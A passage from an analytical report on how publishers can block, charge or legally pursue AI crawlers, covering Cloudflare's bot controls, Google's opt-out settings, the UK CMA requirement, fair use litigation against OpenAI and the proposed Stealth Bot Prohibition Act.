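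Most sites don't use these blocks. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and fewer than 1% block search. TollBit found that the number of its sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% over the year to mid-2025, but without a starting figure, this growth rate shows little about how common blocking had become. Many owners have good reason to allow AI crawlers. Lee gives the example of a furniture shop that wants a chatbot to have information about its sofas. For publishers, blocking may also reduce human traffic somewhat.

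Cloudflare can also put pressure on companies that identify their bots by withdrawing a bot's verified status across its whole network. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth". It should work best on a large AI company that needs access to many sites under its own name. In November, Cloudflare added ways for site owners to see and manage personal agents, which are AI programs that browse for an individual user (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026).

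A newspaper on a suitable network can block GPTBot or ClaudeBot from its pages at little expense. It is less certain that this would keep the articles from OpenAI or Anthropic, since a company can obtain a page in other ways.

### Disguised crawlers and scraping firms

Some companies don't identify their crawlers. In 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers that looked like ordinary browsers. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to detect the crawling. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Lee and Becker suggest that because sites are reluctant to block an established search engine that uses the same crawler for search and training, a newer competitor that sites do block is tempted to hide its crawler in order to catch up.

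An AI company can also pay a scraping firm to fetch pages for it. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026), which draws on an analysis of nearly 40 such vendors, found that AI developers usually combine several methods and move to more sophisticated ones when they meet resistance. A typical publisher has one security product, while a developer can switch between dozens of scraping services. A newspaper's logs could therefore show GPTBot obeying every rule while another program collected the same articles for an AI company. The logs wouldn't show which company, if any, had ordered them.

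TollBit bought the most expensive subscriptions to several commercial scrapers and ran them against 30 prominent publishers' sites, some with paywalls. The scrapers failed completely in only three cases. Elsewhere, some of them retrieved the full text of paywalled articles. The scrapers that TollBit ran against its own test server all identified themselves as ordinary browsers, and none checked robots.txt before taking a page.

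The result is worrying for publishers, but it has limits. TollBit has an interest in alarming findings because it offers publishers a tool for running the same kind of test on their own sites. It chose prominent sites and the strongest scraping products it could buy, so the test is better evidence of what scrapers can do than of what they usually do. The test doesn't measure how often AI companies use these products on news sites, and 30 sites are too few to estimate how many publishers in general have protection that works.

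In the three cases where scrapers got nothing, the publisher's own server enforced the paywall. A scraper posing as a reader is much less of a threat to a newspaper that never sends the full text to visitors without a subscription. This protects only the articles the paper is willing to put behind a paywall, and it may want the whole town to read the investigation into the water company.

The newspaper's defences on its own site can't protect copies that exist elsewhere. Google sued a firm called SerpApi in December 2025, accusing it of getting round Google's security to take content from search results in bulk. Reddit had sued the same firm two months earlier, along with Perplexity and two other vendors. According to TollBit, SerpApi obtained Reddit's content from Google's results pages without accessing Reddit's servers. Google had spent millions of dollars on the system meant to prevent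 this, so a regional newspaper can't expect to do better by itself.

A charge can work without a perfect block, but only if paying is cheaper or less troublesome than the alternatives. TollBit reports that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or $0.0225 a page. The newspaper's price of $0.004 is less than a fifth of that. An AI company that would otherwise use the most expensive scrapers could save money by paying, and would also get reliable access and less legal risk. Paying compares less favourably with using cheaper scrapers. The comparison doesn't apply if the company can do without the article, or if an unprotected site has published the same facts.

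### Readers blocked by mistake

Blocking a crawler by name, such as GPTBot, shuts out almost no readers, because people's browsers don't use that name. Blocking disguised bots is more likely to shut out readers, because a security service has to judge from indirect signs whether a visitor is a person. The better a bot's disguise, the harder it is to distinguish from a reader, so stricter detection blocks more readers as well as more bots.

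It is hard to say how often defences against AI crawlers turn away readers by mistake. Cloudflare gives no error rate in its guide to blocking AI bots. TollBit tested whether scrapers could get in, but didn't report how many readers the same defences blocked. A publisher that wants a figure may have to measure it itself.

Even a low error rate could matter, because readers outnumber bots. TollBit recorded one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of that year. Suppose disguised bots visit the newspaper at the year-end rate, and its detection catches 90% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of readers. For every 100 disguised bots and 3,100 readers, the newspaper would block 90 bots and 31 readers. If all 90 bots came back and each paid $0.004 for a page, it would collect 36 cents, so it would lose money overall if a reader's visit were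 worth more than about 1.2 cents. In practice, many of the bots wouldn't come back to pay, so the newspaper would collect even less.

A newspaper can try to find out how often it would misidentify visitors before it enforces anything. Cloudflare has added a monitoring mode to Precursor, one of its detection tools, that lets customers test it without changing the score Cloudflare uses to judge whether a visitor is a bot.

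It isn't always clear whether a block is a mistake. If a subscriber has Claude operate Chrome to read a newspaper, the visit falls into Cloudflare's Agent category, so a newspaper that blocks agents everywhere turns away a paying reader. Readers who protect their privacy are another difficulty. Lee and Becker concede that a system based on trusted identities may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

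The newspaper could limit its losses by using strict detection only on its most expensive pages. At 10 cents a page, the same 90 bots would bring in $9 if they all paid, and the paper would make money overall unless each lost visit were worth more than about 29 cents. For the weather forecast, it would probably be better off tolerating a few scrapers.

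## Crawlers that serve both search and AI, above all Google's

A newspaper can block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers, because OpenAI indexes pages with a separate crawler. Google doesn't offer that choice, because a single fetch by its main crawler, Googlebot, can supply ordinary search results, AI Overviews (the summaries above those results) and AI Mode, its conversational search. If the regional newspaper blocked Googlebot to keep its water company investigation out of AI Overviews, it would lose its place in ordinary search too. Cloudflare argues that publishers can't give up that search traffic, so they have to accept the AI uses.

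### What charging Googlebot would cost

Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google accounts for about 88% of referral traffic, meaning visits through a link on another service. They don't say which services they counted, and the figure excludes readers who type the newspaper's address or open its app. If the newspaper blocked Googlebot, it would therefore lose less than 88% of its readers, but probably most of those who arrive through a link.

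On Cloudflare, charging Googlebot would effectively block it unless Google set up billing. Suppose 100,000 people a month reach the newspaper through links, 88,000 of them from Google, and each visit is worth one cent. The paper would put $880 a month at risk by trying to charge Googlebot, while Google would lose only one local newspaper from its index of the whole web. At $0.004 a page, Google would have to buy 220,000 pages a month to replace that $880, and a regional paper probably has far fewer pages worth fetching.

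Google's free access also makes it harder to charge anyone else. Weiss and colleagues say that Google can reach about twice as much information as leading AI companies, because site owners who block other crawlers still allow Googlebot. The figure is Cloudflare's own, and its post doesn't explain the calculation, but it is plausible that Google reaches more. An AI company billed by the newspaper can fairly object that a much larger competitor gets the same articles for free.

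### Three uses and their controls

A newspaper might want Google to list its articles in search, object to Google using them to answer questions, and be undecided about letting Google train AI models on them. Different controls govern these uses, and some cover more than a publisher would expect.

To control whether its pages are listed in search, the newspaper can allow or block Googlebot in robots.txt, or use a "noindex" tag to keep a particular page out of the results.

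Controlling display in AI answers is more complicated. Google has long let sites limit how much of a page it quotes, using either a tag on the page or an instruction the server sends with it. These limits keep text out of AI Overviews, but they also remove it from ordinary results, so the investigation would appear there as a headline with no description. In June 2026, Google began to offer a control for AI search features alone. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* that by October Google's help page listed this "Search generative AI control" beside the older options.

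Training has its own control, called Google-Extended. It is a label, not a crawler, that a site can put in robots.txt to tell Google what it may do with pages its crawlers have already collected. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, says that it covers training Google's Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's AI service for businesses. It doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, so a newspaper that disallowed only Google-Extended could still find its investigation summarised above Google's search results.

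A shared control over AI training should arrive in 2027. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a draft by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Under the draft, a site writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but names AI training where it would normally name a crawler. That one rule applies to every participating company and can exempt parts of the site, so the newspaper could refuse training on its articles but allow it on its press releases.

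| Use | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Listing in search | Rule for Googlebot, or a "noindex" tag | Rule for Bingbot, or a "noindex" tag |
| Display in AI answers | Search generative AI control for AI Overviews and AI Mode; Google-Extended for the Gemini app | NoArchive or NoCache tag until 1 March 2027; a new AI Grounding setting |
| Training | Google-Extended; the shared rule from early 2027 | NoArchive or NoCache tag until 1 March 2027; the shared rule from 1 February 2027 |

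Google and Microsoft will treat the shared rule differently. If a site uses it without mentioning Google-Extended, Google plans to act "as if the publisher had disallowed Google-Extended", according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. A newspaper that wanted only to refuse training could therefore also lose its citations in the Gemini app. Microsoft treats training and answers separately. Deutscher (2026), in *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard*, reports that Microsoft's AI Grounding setting will also apply to outside AI tools that rely on its technology. TechRadar adds that one version of the setting lets a site stay in Microsoft's Copilot assistant while refusing the grounding services that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Of the controls in the table, this comes closest to what a publisher selling its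 content would want, because it withholds that content from companies that might pay for it separately.

Cloudflare is testing another signal, specifically for reuse. A site can state in robots.txt that an operator may store nothing, may index and excerpt a page with a link back, or may summarise and reproduce it in full. The middle level roughly matches the traditional arrangement between sites and search engines, but Lee and Becker name no search company that has agreed to follow the signal.

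### Cloudflare's July plan and its September retreat

In July 2026, Cloudflare moved to discourage mixed-use crawling because it wanted operators to run separate crawlers for search, agents and training. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September, Cloudflare would consider everything a crawler does and apply the strictest matching rule. A site that blocked training would then also block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. This included sites whose owners had only switched on the older one-click block on AI bots, though they could opt out before the deadline.

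The plan could have put more pressure on Google than any single newspaper could. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare, and about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training, so if nobody had opted out, about one site in thirty might have blocked Googlebot on the same day. But those sites would have lost their search visitors immediately, while Google could have waited to see how many owners gave in. Some sites would have disappeared from search because their owners had ticked a box a year earlier for a different reason.

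Cloudflare began to soften the plan on 21 August. Lee set four conditions under which a mixed-use crawler could keep its access to a site that disallowed training:

- Its operator must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt.
- It must let sites opt out of AI summaries.
- It must show site owners which of their pages it made available for training, along with figures on their search results.
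- It must show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's traditional search results.

On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) labelled crawlers under this arrangement "Accountable" and described the arrangement as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Their crawlers can therefore still enter a site set to Disallow, subject only to a robots.txt request not to train on its pages. Cloudflare also turned existing training blocks into such requests, Rijo reports, so a newspaper that had blocked training since 2025 stayed in Google's search results.

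Cloudflare tightened its stricter settings. Block used to exempt mixed-use crawlers, but it now shuts out Googlebot completely. "Block on pages with ads" is almost as dangerous for a newspaper that depends on advertising, because it keeps Googlebot away from the pages that earn money when searchers visit. For most newspapers that want to refuse AI training, Disallow is the only one of these settings that makes sense.

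### What depends on the operators' good faith

A Disallow rule in robots.txt keeps the article from GPTBot, but Googlebot still fetches it for search, so the newspaper has to trust Google to honour a request not to train on it. The newspaper's server logs look the same whether or not Google complies, and neither the newspaper nor Cloudflare can see inside Google's training systems.

The reports that Lee's third condition requires should help, but Google would compile them itself. If Google were caught breaking its promise, Cloudflare could withdraw the Accountable label and block Googlebot on every site that disallows training. Those sites would then lose their search traffic, an outcome Cloudflare backed away from in September, so the threat isn't entirely convincing. Google's better reason to comply is probably legal, since a regulator or plaintiff could use a broken public promise as evidence.

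Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs, but Bing's support for the shared robots.txt rule was still pending in September, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Microsoft was then aiming for early 2027, and in October it said it would honour the rule from 1 February 2027. Until then, Bingbot can still fetch pages from a site that sets the rule to Disallow, but Microsoft won't read that instruction. The newspaper can use Microsoft's older NoArchive tag to opt out in the meantime, but it has to add the new settings before 1 March, when the old tag stops working as an AI opt-out.

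Even when companies follow the shared rule, it doesn't affect articles they have already collected, TechRadar points out, and it permits training on any site that states no preference. Like the rest of robots.txt, it also doesn't block crawlers, so it gives publishers no point at which to ask for payment.

### The UK requires an opt-out

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can write binding rules for Google because it has designated the company as having "strategic market status" in search. It imposed the first on 3 June 2026, in its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and explain clearly how it uses that content. It must also credit publishers with clear links in AI results and let them refuse to have their content used to fine-tune AI models, as Fortune (2026)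 reported. The rule gives the same rights to anyone who puts content on the web for people in Britain, including bloggers and national newspapers.

The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google-Extended never did, as well as Google's wider generative AI services. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that publishers can opt out without losing their search ranking and that Google will offer the controls worldwide. A newspaper in Ohio may therefore benefit from the British rule, but the CMA couldn't help it if Google withdrew the controls there.

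Google largely went along with the opt-out. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google had announced in March that it was developing one, which the CMA took as a sign that the work wouldn't be very onerous. Google told the CMA that it could also build controls for individual pages, but would need the nine-month implementation period, which would run to March 2027 if counted from the June decision. Page-level control matters to the regional newspaper, which might want to withhold its investigation but let Google summarise the weather forecast.

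Publishers at first had to decide whether to opt out without knowing how it would affect their traffic. When Google began offering the opt-out in June, it hadn't yet released the necessary click data, according to *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026). Google must supply impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI search features, according to the CMA's August summary, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026). It may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a newspaper could learn that AI answers send it few readers without learning which feature is responsible. The number of clicks that publishers lose to AI Overviews is disputed.

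None of these obligations requires Google to pay. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen news organisations' position in negotiating content deals. This is plausible, because Google had little reason to buy what publishers couldn't withhold. But if a newspaper opts out and another site repeats its report that a water company has paid its fine, Google can still answer a question about the fine from that site, and the newspaper loses the citation. The opt-out gives a newspaper real leverage only if Google can't find a good substitute or if many publishers refuse together.

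Separate crawlers would do more for a publisher that wants to charge. If Google used a separate crawler to fetch pages for AI answers, the publisher's content delivery network could quote that crawler a price and let the search crawler in for free. The publisher could also check its own logs to see whether Google was respecting a refusal. But Google would have to fetch many pages twice, adding traffic to every site. Under the CMA's approach, Googlebot still makes one free fetch and Google decides afterwards how to use the page, so any payment for AI answers would have to depend on use, as in the licensing programme Google has begun to offer some publishers.

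### The European investigation and the American suits

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers could refuse only by giving up access to Google Search. Google responded that the case risked stifling innovation in a very competitive market. In antitrust cases the Commission can order a company to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Fines go to the EU's budget, so publishers would receive money only if the Commission required Google to compensate them or Google offered to do so to settle the case.

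In the US, Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. Chegg, an online study service, had brought a similar case that February. Penske's suit is a competition claim, unlike the copyright suits publishers have brought against other AI companies. Penske argues that Google abuses its power in search by requiring publishers to supply material for AI answers in order to appear in search results. Google called the claims meritless and said AI Overviews send visitors to a wider range of sites.

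Penske asked for damages as well as an order to stop the practice, so its suit offers a more direct route to money than the CMA's rule. American antitrust law lets a successful plaintiff recover three times its losses. Penske would have to prove that Google's conduct caused a measurable loss, which is difficult because search traffic rises and falls for many reasons. Any award would go to Penske alone, so the regional newspaper would need its own suit or a settlement that included it.

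## What the law gives a publisher who is not paid

An AI company that loads the regional newspaper's investigation of the water company without paying has copied it. In the United States, copying an article without permission infringes copyright unless the copier has a legal defence. The newspaper has to register the article with the US Copyright Office before it can sue. If it registers before the copying, or within three months of publication, it can normally claim at least $750 per work without proving any loss. Otherwise it has to prove its loss, and a court might reasonably start from the paper's posted price of $0.004. Since 2024 the Copyright Office has let news sites register a month's updates together, so even a small paper can register routinely.

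### The fair use defence

AI companies mostly answer such claims with fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission or payment. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, is much more likely to qualify.

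In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training on books was transformative and, on the facts before them, fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, however, the judge refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors' evidence was weak. He thought authors could often win by proving "market dilution", meaning that large numbers of AI-written works had reduced sales of their own. Neither decision binds the New York court hearing the largest group of news cases.

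### Training and grounding are separate copies

The New York cases before Judge Sidney Stein concern both kinds of copying. OpenAI defends each kind separately in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its September request for a ruling without a trial. Its arguments on the four factors are roughly as follows.

| Factor | Copying to train a model | Copying to ground an answer |
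|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning patterns of language and facts about the world | Extracting facts for a new response that cites its sources |
| Nature of the work | Published and highly factual | Published and highly factual |
| Amount | Whole articles, which the model is designed not to display | Excerpts, with a limit on the words taken from any one source |
| Effect on the market | No measurable harm, and most of the *Times* articles are decades old | Any lost visits result from the use of facts, which nobody owns |

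OpenAI seems to have a stronger case on training. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that reproduced the publishers' text word for word. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* points out that the publishers instead count the 10.8 million articles they say the companies took. The figures don't conflict, since the first concerns ChatGPT's output and the second its training material.

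The low rate of word-for-word copying matters less for grounding, because an answer about the water company's fine can replace a visit to the newspaper without repeating a sentence of the article. The age of the *Times* articles doesn't help OpenAI here either, because the investigation is new. A more relevant decision came from the same New York court in 2013, when it held that Meltwater, a monitoring service, had not made fair use of the Associated Press's articles. Meltwater crawled news sites and sent its subscribers excerpts that matched their searches. Those excerpts were in the publishers' own words, however, and ChatGPT mostly doesn't copy the wording of its sources.

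The federal government supports OpenAI on training. The United States (2026) told the court that a misunderstanding of fair use could hold back scientific progress. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government also argued that judges should assess each use separately, so that an infringing answer wouldn't make the training unlawful. That approach could also help publishers, because a win for OpenAI on training would leave grounding undecided.

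The publishers allege that "Browse", the feature that lets ChatGPT look things up on the web, made many copies. OpenAI says in its brief that in over 96% of those instances it received only a short snippet in search results from Microsoft's Bing and never requested the page from the publisher's site. Publishers couldn't have used pay per crawl to bill OpenAI for those copies, whether or not the copies were legal.

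### Facts are free to everyone

Copyright protects a newspaper's wording but not the facts it reports. So ChatGPT may tell its users that a water company hasn't paid a fine, even if a reporter spent six months finding that out. The Supreme Court has held that effort alone doesn't earn copyright protection, and OpenAI bases much of its case on this rule.

But the system has to copy some or all of the article to reach the facts. OpenAI relies on older cases that allowed such copying, including one in which a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports the publishers' reply that this reasoning would leave technology companies free to copy entire articles.

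A summary can also infringe if it follows the original too closely. In 2025 Stein held that two works aren't similar in the legal sense if they share only facts and ideas. That November, another judge in the same court let publishers proceed with a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied their expression as well. A one-line answer about the fine is almost certainly safe, but an answer that retells the investigation in the same order and with the reporter's phrases may not be.

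New York law also recognises a narrow claim for "hot news", from a 1918 case in which a news agency took a rival's war reports. It applies when a competitor free-rides on time-sensitive reporting and so threatens the incentive to produce it. The claim is unlikely to help publishers much. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected investment banks' hot news claim against a website that reported their stock recommendations, partly because the site gathered the news itself and credited the banks. ChatGPT can also credit its sources, but it's harder to argue that it gathers news.

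### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

The fourth factor, market harm, will probably matter most to a publisher that sells access. OpenAI says it has caused no such harm. An economist it hired found that people who started using ChatGPT didn't visit the plaintiffs' sites any less, and OpenAI says the publishers' experts offered no measurement of their own. It also argues that a lost visit wouldn't count as market harm if the reader only wanted a fact, citing the 2015 *Google Books* decision, which allowed Google to copy whole books to show searchers snippets.

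The publishers could point to lost fees instead of lost readers. In 1994 the appeals court whose decisions bind Stein ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. A clearing house already sold licences for such copying, so the court counted the unpaid fees as harm. Pay Per Crawl and TollBit look rather like that clearing house, and OpenAI has signed agreements with many publishers. Because these systems make it easy to pay, publishers that sell through them may have stronger claims against companies that don't pay.

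One objection to counting lost fees is that it is circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if every such fee counted, no unpaid copying could be fair. Courts deal with this by ignoring fees for transformative uses, and both California judges refused to count lost fees for training licences. Publishers may do better with grounding, because its purpose is closer to that of the original article and they already sell access for that use.

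### The news cases in late 2026

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Stein is handling its case together with those of other news publishers. The two companies and the publishers asked him on 4 September 2026 to decide central questions before any trial. Each side's last written arguments were due on 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warns that a win for OpenAI could undermine publishers' ability to control and sell their content.

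The publishers also want to hold OpenAI responsible for infringing answers that its users obtain, a claim Stein let survive in 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Cox v. Sony* had removed the claim's legal basis, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Stein later refused to let the *Times* and a group of regional papers allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in OpenAI's training, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*.

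Local papers have begun to sue as well. Publishers of nearly 400 titles brought a case against OpenAI and Microsoft, and on 29 June a judge asked them why their case shouldn't wait for the main ruling (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026). The *Seattle Times*, *Newsday* and USA Today Co have also sued OpenAI (Tobitt, *News generative AI deals revealed*, 2026). The regional newspaper could save money by waiting for Stein's ruling, but it can't wait indefinitely, because US copyright claims generally expire after three years.

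Tobitt also reports newer cases against Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine. US newspapers including the *Times* have sued Brave. News Corp is suing it too, and accuses it of scraping News Corp's content and selling it to AI companies. If that is true, an AI company could get News Corp's articles from Brave without sending a crawler that News Corp could charge.

The other new case is a suit by Canadian news publishers against Anthropic. If Canadian law applies, Anthropic can't use the American fair use defence. Canada instead has "fair dealing", which covers only listed purposes such as research, education and news reporting. Anthropic would first have to show that its copying was for one of those purposes, but it may still have a defence because Canadian courts interpret "research" broadly.

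### When a barrier counts as a lock

A publisher may have a separate claim if the AI company bypassed a technical barrier to get the article. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act, at least 50,000 times the newspaper's price for the page.

Robots.txt doesn't qualify, at least in Stein's court. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt instructions, and Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed the claim. According to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025), he compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's own understanding of the file, but Stein refused permission.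 His reading of the statute seems right, because robots.txt is only a request.

A bot paywall has a much better chance of counting as an access control under the DMCA. A measure qualifies if getting the work normally requires some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority. A server that returns HTTP 402 and withholds the article until the crawler pays appears to meet that test. A program that forged a paying company's signature to get the article would fairly clearly circumvent the measure.

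A scraper that poses as a reader is a harder case, because the newspaper gives the investigation to any ordinary browser for free. The scraper's operator could argue that the page was open to anyone. Reddit's suit against Perplexity may help settle the question. Tobitt reports that a judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to bypass access controls and get Reddit's material through outside scrapers, though Reddit still has to prove it.

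Stein's decision may also weaken claims that a crawler trespassed on a publisher's computers or broke the federal law on computer access. Courts deciding such claims ask whether a technological "gate" was open or closed. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that scrapers will cite the ruling to argue that robots.txt is legally irrelevant. A newspaper that wants to keep these claims available should therefore block crawlers at the server.

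The DMCA also forbids removing bylines, titles and similar information in order to help or hide infringement. In December 2025, Stein let Ziff Davis pursue this claim. OpenAI argues that its software was extracting readable text from web pages, not trying to remove bylines, and that the claim fails anyway if training is fair use. The publishers would have to overcome both arguments.

### Whether posted terms bind a crawler's operator

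A newspaper can publish its terms in a Really Simple Licensing file or in a 402 response, where perhaps only a machine will read them. Those terms can still bind an AI company, because US law lets a company form a contract through its software. But the newspaper has to show that the AI company had notice of the terms and did something that amounted to accepting them.

The best precedent for publishers is *Register.com v. Verio*, from 2004. Verio's program queried a database of website owners every day, and each reply came with terms of use. The appeals court held Verio to those terms because Verio knew about them and kept taking the data. By the same reasoning, an AI company that keeps fetching articles after repeated notices may have agreed to the newspaper's conditions. Notice is much harder to prove if the terms are in a file that the crawler never opened, although a letter to the company's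 lawyers would help. If the crawler receives a 402 response and leaves, the company owes nothing because it hasn't taken any content.

Even a valid contract may not be enforceable, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect essentially the same rights. For this reason, Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) explains. In 2022 the appeals court in New York likewise rejected a contract claim against Google by Genius, a lyrics website whose terms forbade commercial copying.

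Copyright law is less likely to override a promise to pay than a ban on copying. The same appeals court held in 2012 that it didn't override a television producer's alleged promise to pay for an idea. The newspaper's terms should therefore state a price and make clear that taking the article means agreeing to pay it. This helps most against a company that accepts the price and then doesn't pay. Contract law offers little against a company that never agrees to anything.

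A publisher can also weaken its case by not objecting. OpenAI argues that publishers who knew about its Browse feature and didn't block it gave implied permission, and it says that the *Times* waited nearly a year before using robots.txt to refuse the relevant bot. A clear refusal in robots.txt can therefore be useful evidence that a publisher never agreed, even though the file doesn't itself keep bots out. OpenAI's argument is less convincing for recent fetches, because it can hardly treat a missing robots.txt rule as permission when it no longer says that ChatGPT-User complies with such rules.

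### Reserving content in the European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns and other information. Publishers can opt out by expressly reserving that use "in an appropriate manner", which for public web pages includes machine-readable means. They can't opt out of a separate exception for research organisations and cultural institutions mining for scientific research.

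If a European newspaper reserves the rights to its articles, a company needs a licence to train on them. The newspaper doesn't have to prove market harm, so it avoids much of the legal argument in American cases. But it does have to make the reservation properly. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that Dutch publishers couldn't rely on a robots.txt file against a news aggregator, because the file refused only certain named AI bots. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that a photo agency's reservation, written in ordinary prose, hadn't been machine-readable by the standards of 2021. A newspaper would be wise to refuse AI training generally, in a form that software can read, rather than just list specific crawlers.

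The EU's AI Act supports this right. Since August 2025 it has required companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations. Newspapers still have trouble finding out whether their articles were used to train a model, and a reservation does not affect copies a company lawfully made beforehand.

How Article 4 applies to grounding is less certain. An AI company could argue that grounding is mining, since software analyses the text to extract information. A publisher could answer that the system is supplying the article's content to a reader, which the exception for making copies doesn't cover. EU press publishers also have their own two-year right over online uses of their articles, but it doesn't cover links, "very short extracts" or facts.

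### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

None of these claims is much use if the newspaper can't tell who took its article. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is meant to solve that problem. It would prohibit sending an undisclosed bot to a website in a way that is likely to damage or burden the site's technical or commercial operation. It would separately prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI.

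The bill would require a bot to give an accurate name and state what its operator intends to do with the page, such as training, search indexing or grounding. This goes further than a Web Bot Auth signature, which covers only identity. The bill also covers anyone who "causes" a stealth bot to be deployed, so an AI company that hired a scraping firm to run one could still be liable.

The bill gives the newspaper no right to sue, so it would have to persuade the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general to act. The Commission could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, as much as the newspaper would earn from 13.25 million fetches at $0.004 each. The bill doesn't specify whether each fetch is a separate violation. A state attorney general could sue and ask for compensation for the state's residents.

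The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. Three members of the House introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Stan (2026), in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*, reported the industry's lobbying in September. In November, Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version, with a letter of support from 131 organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*.

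The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, accept that badly behaved crawlers can slow websites or take them offline, but say the bill misses those bots and hurts everyone else. Journalists and researchers sometimes need anonymity. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, gives the example of a researcher who sends automated requests to find out whether a shop charges people different prices. If the researcher had to announce the study first, the shop could change its behaviour.

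The bill partly allows for this. An undisclosed bot breaks the first prohibition only if it is likely to cause harm, and the second applies only in connection with generative AI. A price study that sent only a few requests might therefore be legal. But "commercial operation" is vague, and a shop could claim that an embarrassing investigation burdened its business. The sponsors could answer much of the objection by exempting journalism and research.

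New York's legislature passed its own bill in June, and in August the bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. According to the Internet Archive (2026), it would require operators of automated tools to disclose their identity, affiliation, purpose and all potential uses of the public news content they access. The Internet Archive fears that the bill would also stop useful bots.

An AI company could obey the federal bill and still pay nothing. GPTBot already identifies itself, and if the newspaper's server sends it the investigation, the bill doesn't make its operator owe anything. The bill also doesn't change fair use. News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* calls disclosure a "first step" towards a market for news content, which is fair. Honest identification would help the newspaper send its price to the right company, but the company could still decline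 to buy the article.

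## How a publisher can set a price per access

A newspaper that can quote a price to the right company still has to decide how much to ask. Its costs don't help much, because sending another copy of the water company investigation costs almost nothing. It needs to know the most the AI company would pay for the article, but it sees only whether the crawler paid. If a crawler buys the article at $0.004, its operator might have been willing to pay ten times as much. If the crawler leaves without it, the operator might have been willing to pay $0.003, or might not have wanted the article at any price.

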